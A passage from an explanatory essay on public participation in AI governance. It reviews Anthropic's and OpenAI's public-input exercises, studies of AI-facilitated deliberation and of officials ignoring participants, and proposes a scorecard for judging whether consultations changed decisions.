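The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two performed almost equally on language and mathematics tests, but the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including disability. This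 is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, so they could not establish that participants got the behaviour they asked for.

Both were research models, and Anthropic had no obligation to use the results. The company later said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped Anthropic with a newer constitution, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. These experts may give better advice than survey respondents, but they were not chosen to represent the public.

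### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The grants covered only how models behave, though OpenAI acknowledged that other matters, such as the economic impact of AI, might also benefit from democratic oversight (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

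OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the ten winning teams learned, out of nearly 1,000 that applied. Each team used its own sample and method. The methods included video discussions, chatbots that asked people about their values, and tokens that let voters show how strongly they felt. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported. But each of its sessions included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, and a majority vote left them with rules they strongly opposed.

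Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so one session may record a passing view. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more enthusiastic about how models behave. These recruits resemble the trusting half in the invented example, and a quota based on age and income would not correct for their optimism. Two teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. This belief is close to internal efficacy, but it doesn't mean participants expected OpenAI to follow their advice.

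The grants led OpenAI to form a team to build public input into its models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. In August 2025, after these pilots, the company published *Collective alignment*, which reports a survey of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and gave each participant between 5 and 20 of them. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

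The researchers also had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% may overstate support for the rules themselves. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have reproduced what people generally like, even where the Model Spec was vague.

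OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. It never asked participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant, which it lists as a limitation. It said it was less likely to accept changes to higher-ranking rules, especially those at the "platform" level, which users cannot override. Many safety limits are at that level, so the public had the least influence over the rules that matter most for safety.

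| | Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Democratic Inputs (2023) | Collective alignment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,002 US adults | Different for each of ten teams | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| Method | Votes on short statements | Discussions, chatbots, votes and others | Ranking four answers to a prompt |
| Question | What rules should a chatbot follow? | How could the public help set such rules? | Which answers are best? |
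| What changed | A research model, then one principle for Claude 3 | OpenAI formed a new team | Some wording in the Model Spec |
| Was the company bound? | No | No | No |
| Release, pausing or risk thresholds? | Not asked | Outside the grants' scope | Not asked |

Companies have continued this kind of work. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment. Rose, who used to work at Meta, describes a programme Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The programme has grown into a consortium of several companies that asks people around the world how AI companies should design their products. Rose calls the original programme one of the most ambitious by any private company, but he names no decision that Meta or the consortium changed because of it.

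### Whether AI should run the discussion

Several of OpenAI's grant teams used AI to transcribe or summarise what participants said. AI makes it cheaper to consult thousands of people, but it may put off those who distrust it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this with 1,850 adults in Germany whom the polling company Ipsos recruited by quota. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

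Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a discussion, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to humans for each person, then asked how interested that person would be in joining such a discussion. Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task. This is a small effect, since answers had a standard deviation of about 2 points. People also expected the quality of AI-run discussions to be 0.29 points lower.

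The average hides a large difference between people. Those who saw few risks in AI were about equally willing to join either kind of session, while those who saw many risks were much less interested when AI was involved. A panel on AI safety needs the second group. If AI facilitation cut the distrustful half's acceptance rate in the invented example from 2% to 1%, only 50 distrustful people would volunteer for 50 seats. The organiser would have to take all of them, and one refusal would leave a seat empty.

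The experiment measured people's stated interest in a session they had only read about. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that experiencing AI facilitation could change people's minds, since participants in an earlier study by Tessler and colleagues were more satisfied with it than with human facilitation. But people have to decide whether to accept an invitation before they have that experience.

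The type of task also matters. Respondents disliked the idea of AI summarising or organising arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use, but accepted AI fact-checkers about as readily as human ones. One of the grant teams found that people trusted a process in which AI drafted policy clauses as long as experts selected among them or participants held a final vote. The Swiss panel used no AI. For a panel on AI safety, human facilitators are the safer choice, with AI limited to tasks that members have approved.

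### Obstacles inside the companies

An older study, *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), helps explain why companies' exercises have been so limited. It draws on interviews with nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts. The interviews began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and ended in January 2023. Most of the interviewees were interested in public participation, but few could describe a project they had run themselves. When companies did consult outsiders, they generally asked specialists rather than members of the public.

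Interviewees gave several reasons. Participation costs a lot, and its benefits are hard to measure. No team was responsible for it, so it depended on enthusiasts whom the company did not reward. Some held back because they did not want to exploit people from disadvantaged groups for good publicity. Companies also saw little to gain from publishing what they had done, and one interviewee thought details of their methods might count as trade secrets.

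General-purpose models made public engagement harder. People can judge a hiring tool by imagining a job application, but they have little to picture when a model has so many uses. One interviewee described a public discussion of AI's possible benefits and harms that lacked focus and, in the company's view, had no useful effect. A panel on model releases would have the same problem unless the organiser gave it specific cases, such as a model that finds flaws in hospital software.

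Participants in the projects that interviewees described had no power over decisions. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common such pressure was, and the study predates the exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI. Those companies have since published their methods and much of their data, which makes the process less secret, but participants still have no power over decisions.

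### Who chooses the question and who decides

Critics object that companies choose what to ask the public and still make the final decision themselves. In the exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, participants could say how a chatbot should answer but not whether the company should build or release it. A company that asks only about tone and political balance can claim public support without facing any challenge to its most dangerous plans. On Arnstein's ladder, this is consultation at best. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues more broadly that adding participation uses up resources and is the wrong remedy, and that it would be better to make the government bodies that already oversee technology more democratic.

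OpenAI says it keeps the final decision because its participants judged one prompt at a time and did not have to consider wider effects, such as whether a more permissive rule would let someone manipulate people on a large scale. This is a good reason not to turn survey rankings directly into rules, but a much weaker reason to ignore a panel that has spent four days learning about manipulation and has heard the company's arguments. Companies that want to keep the final say because the public is poorly informed could address this by teaching a sample of the public about the issue.

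Rose accepts that public input has often stayed separate from companies' main decisions. He suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council", which could move from giving input towards overseeing companies. His precedent is Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body of experts that reviews the company's content decisions. He does not specify the council's powers, and without any, its input could also stay separate from companies' main decisions.

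A developer could answer the critics by letting a panel make one decision about risk and promising to follow it. A risk threshold is the best candidate because setting one is rarely urgent. For example, members could decide how sure testers must be that a model can't break into a well-protected network before the company may release it.

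## Checking whether participation changed the decision

If a developer promises to follow a panel's decision, anyone can check later whether it did. Most organisations promise only to consider what people tell them, so it is much harder to tell whether participation changed the decision. Counting meetings or participants doesn't help, because even a large and well-run exercise can leave the decision unchanged.

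### Five questions to ask in order

A reviewer should start by asking whether the decision was still open when people gave their views. The reviewer can compare the dates of contracts, budgets and launch announcements with those of the consultation. Colombia's science ministry, for example, published its final AI plan six days after comments closed. A decision may also be only partly open. A company that has decided to release a model may still be undecided about how long to test it.

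The reviewer should next check the invitation to see whether participants knew beforehand how much authority they had. An organiser who doesn't describe the panel's role until the final report can make any outcome look intended.

Third, can the reviewer trace each recommendation to an acceptance or a reasoned refusal? *Tracing the Impact of Proposals from Participatory Processes* (Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith, 2016) describes an attempt to do this for 611 proposals from 39 local exercises in Spain, which took 162 interviews. Some exercises had produced no final list of proposals, and others had produced several, which organisers sometimes merged in ways that participants could not check. A numbered list that participants approve before they leave would prevent most of these problems.

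The reviewer also has to decide what counts as carrying out a proposal. In Spain, 29 proposals ran for a few years before the authority dropped them, and 41 changed so much that they arguably no longer resembled the originals. It is therefore worth checking both when the organisation replies and a year or two later.

The fourth question, whether anything changed because of participation, is the hardest, and answering it requires evidence of what the organisation was planning before it asked anyone.

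Finally, the reviewer can ask a few participants whether they learned the outcome, since they may not have seen a reply posted on a web page. Spanish authorities usually gave no public explanation when they rejected a proposal or changed it substantially.

### Which proposals authorities choose

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) statistically analysed the 571 proposals for which the same project had reliable information on outcomes. Authorities had fully carried out 35% of them. The rest were split about evenly between partial implementation and rejection.

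The authorities implemented more proposals than sceptics might expect, but they were selective. Proposals that fitted existing policy had a 42% chance of full implementation, compared with 26% for those that challenged it. The chance was 46% for proposals that both the governing politicians and the responsible officials fully supported, and 17% for the rest. Expensive proposals also did worse.

Font and colleagues think authorities would probably have carried out many of the successful proposals without participation, though they did not measure how many. The overall figures may also be too favourable, because the worst exercises leave few documents to study and local officials supplied much of the information. Most of the proposals were modest, such as a walking trail from a castle. A proposal to delay a profitable AI model would probably face more resistance.

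How the exercise was run also mattered. Proposals from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, had a 51% chance of full implementation, compared with 30% for other proposals. The researchers suggest this is because the authority has already set the money aside and participants often help oversee the spending. An AI developer could copy both features by reserving money for extra safety tests before a panel meets and letting some members check how it is spent.

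### A scorecard for 20 recommendations

In this invented example, two AI developers each ask a panel how they should test models before release. Each panel makes 20 recommendations.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Already planned | 9 | 1 |
| Newly adopted | 5 | 6 |
| Refused with reasons | 4 | 13 |
| Unanswered | 2 | 0 |
| Headline adoption rate | 70% | 35% |
| Newly adopted, as a share of all 20 | 25% | 30% |
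| Answered | 90% | 100% |

Company A accurately announces that it accepted 14 of the 20 recommendations, but it had already planned nine of them. Company B's headline acceptance rate is half as high, although its panel led to one more new measure and every member can find out what happened to each proposal. If the public compared only the headline rates, a company could do well by steering its panel towards measures it had already planned.

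The nine recommendations that Company A had already planned still show that a group of ordinary people agreed with the company, and they may make the plans harder to cancel. The company should report them as support for its plans, not as changes the panel brought about.

The counts also give every recommendation equal weight. Suppose Company A's five new measures concern the wording of its test reports, while the two recommendations it left unanswered would have let outside testers delay a launch. The panel would have had no influence over the decision that mattered most. A reviewer should therefore publish the recommendations next to the scores and ask the panel to mark the three it considers most important before the company replies.

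To sort cases correctly into the first two rows, the reviewer needs a record of what the company planned before the panel met. The company could give an outside auditor a dated list of its plans, and the auditor would compare the list with budgets and minutes. Without that check, a company that wanted its panel to look influential could leave plans off the list and later present them as the panel's ideas.

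### Eighty AI projects and what was on the table

A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives. The vast majority consulted people on narrow details and gave them no real power to decide. The review is almost certainly *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), which has the same number and nearly the same wording.

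The 80 "initiatives" are research articles. Delgado and colleagues searched computing and AI conference papers for terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design" and kept those that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. Two of the researchers then coded each article by why the project involved people, who took part, what they could influence and how. For each question, they placed the project on a scale from consulting people to letting them own the process.

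| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model itself, such as its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Discuss early on how they would take part | 0 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

According to the review, only a handful of projects let participants drive or own any part of the design, though it gives no single count of projects that shared real decision power. Participation mostly came after project leaders had settled the project's purpose. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

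The zero for ruling out AI may partly reflect how the researchers chose articles. They selected articles about designing AI systems, so they probably missed projects that participants had stopped. The sample also consists of published research, so it can't be used to estimate how often companies or governments share power when they consult the public about a release or a law.

Interviews with 12 of the articles' authors help explain the low counts. Managers' targets and short timetables left little room for participation, and one interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Some teams used stand-ins, such as teachers who played the part of children. Others trained a model to predict what participants would choose. In one such project, many participants' priorities changed during the exercise, so a model trained on their early answers would have represented views they no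 longer held. A reviewer should therefore check who took part and when.

*To be truly participative* adds that even well-designed participation often ends at launch. Its author, who has done fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, found that control then returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. New data and updates keep changing AI systems, so a panel's influence can disappear even if no one formally reverses a decision. The five questions are worth asking again after each major update.

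### How records can filter out the strongest objections

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) suggest why participation so often changes little. They call their explanation the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify social life into categories they can administer.

The argument has three steps. An institution can only account for participation it has documented. It chooses the categories to document, such as attendance, themes and feedback on features, before anyone speaks. The objections that would constrain it most, such as "do not install this system at all", don't fit those categories. The institution therefore omits them or records them as one preference among many, and can still truthfully report that it consulted people. This can happen even if every official involved is sincere.

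Anthropic's public constitution project is a small example from an AI developer. The moderators had a sensible reason for removing statements that a constitution could not put into effect, but participants could not use the exercise to question anything outside the category Anthropic had chosen.

Pandey and Saxena tested their argument on 22 documents from three American cases. They looked at whose voice appears in each document, how it describes public input and official decisions, where that input appears, and what is missing.

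In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county said that community engagement had been a priority and reported six meetings. But the outside participants named in its evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, not the families whose data the tool uses. Other research had recorded that affected families objected to the tool because it treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. None of the official documents lists this objection as something the county considered and rejected.

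Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition software in 2017 without public input or council approval. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty objected that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and a councillor who explained his vote spoke instead about crime victims, who he said wanted every available tool.

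The city council in Oakland, California, may approve surveillance technology only after considering advice from a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four conditions for the process's partial success: a power to refuse that existed before any particular proposal, a body independent of the police, a duty on the city to justify the technology, and yearly reports. But a lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents from the commission, and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff. The commission also cannot veto the council's decision.

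The Detroit case fits the theory less well than the Allegheny one. The councillors heard the objection and voted against it, so the obstacle may have been a lack of votes rather than a lack of suitable categories. The evidence about that meeting comes from a local radio station's report, which can't show what the official minutes left out. Three cases chosen to illustrate different versions of a mechanism are also weak evidence of how common it is.

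Pandey and Saxena say they would be wrong if good design alone, without outside legal authority, had even once made officials answerable to a community for a public AI system already in use. They found no such case in the research they reviewed. But their test excludes cases in which participants persuaded an agency to abandon a system before it was used, and such a case would be at least as strong a counterexample.

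A more direct test would be to change the form. An agency could add a category for "do not install this", require a written answer to every entry, and compare its later decisions with those of similar agencies that kept the old form. If its decisions changed, the categories mattered, and better records could help even without a new law. If the agency filled in the form carefully but decided as before, the problem would be who holds power.

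In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) is more hopeful about better records. In studies of how Montreal residents judged their streets, discussion brought them closer to agreement on some criteria but left real disagreements. He proposes that cities keep logs of such disagreements instead of averaging them away. Such a log would record the views of a panel's minority, though somebody would still have to act on it.

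### Whether being ignored puts people off

People who see no effect from taking part have good reason to stop. In the participation formula, an ignored recommendation lowers p for the next invitation, while the next exercise takes just as much time. Pandey and Saxena also argue that repeated silence from officials is itself a harm, because it wears down people's ability to act politically. Their evidence is mainly one person, Petty, who described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning.

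The Detroit campaign continued, however, and in 2021 it won an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, although the police can skip these steps in emergencies that they define themselves. Some people whom officials ignore may therefore look for another way to exert pressure instead of giving up.

In a 1990 psychology experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students thought a work target was set most fairly when they could comment before the experimenter chose it. Students who could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change the target, still thought the procedure fairer than did students who could not comment at all. People may be less forgiving when more is at stake or when officials have ignored them several times.

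Two later studies found that ignoring participants' recommendations can backfire. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere ran an online experiment with about 3,100 people in Belgium, published in 2023. Compared with when politicians decided without a citizens' panel, political support was higher when the government adopted a panel's recommendations and lower when it rejected them. The respondents only read about a panel, so people who had given up several weekends to serve on one might react more strongly.

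In the other study, reported in 2012, Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel surveyed 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation. Those who thought managers asked for their views without intending to consider them were less likely to speak up and had more conflict with colleagues. A single survey can't show which came first, since employees who already distrusted their managers may have assumed the request was insincere.

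None of the three studies tracked whether people accepted the next invitation. An organiser could do this quite cheaply by inviting all the panel members to another exercise a year later. It could then compare acceptance rates among members whose main proposal it had adopted, refused with reasons or left unanswered. It could also ask members how likely the organisation is to respond to people like them, once before the panel and again after the reply. It should count everyone who sat on the first panel, because those who have given up are the least likely to answer a follow-up survey.

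### When causes are mixed

One objection to checking whether participation changed a decision is that nobody can isolate its influence. A developer might lengthen its safety tests for three reasons at once: a panel asked for it, a rival's model had caused an accident, and a new law was coming. Nobody can say what share of the change was due to the panel.

A reviewer doesn't need such a figure. In the invented example, suppose the law would have required one of Company A's five new measures anyway. The reviewer can move that measure out of the "newly adopted" row, leaving four. If the cause is unclear, the reviewer can report a range, such as "between two and four".

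When an organisation makes many similar decisions, it can measure participants' influence more precisely. A developer revising 40 refusal rules could have staff draft all of them, send a random 20 to a panel, and then compare how many rules in each set change before publication. If staff rewrote 12 of the rules the panel reviewed and five of the others, the panel probably accounts for about seven of the changes. This wouldn't work for a single decision, such as whether to release one model.

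Any scorecard will also miss some influence. Managers may drop a risky plan because they know a panel would ask about it, or return years later to an idea they once refused. Font and colleagues note that some long-term proposals might have done better if the researchers had checked ten years later.

### When refusal is the right answer

A good process can also end in a justified refusal. If a panel asked a developer to publish every security flaw its model finds, the developer should refuse to publish those that nobody has fixed yet. A target for the share of recommendations adopted would push the developer to accept bad advice or to invite only harmless suggestions.

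The scorecard counts a reasoned refusal as an answer. The body that refuses should respond to the panel's actual argument, name the person who decided and say what evidence would change the decision. A general assurance such as "We take safety seriously and will keep this under review" does none of these.

A company could easily write polished reasons for refusing every proposal it dislikes. One safeguard is to compare its responses across proposals. If it accepts every proposal that requires no sacrifice and refuses every one that could delay a launch, its reasons deserve less trust, even if each sounds plausible. Another safeguard is to send the refusals back to the panel and ask members whether the company understood their proposals, which they can confirm even if they disagree with the decision.
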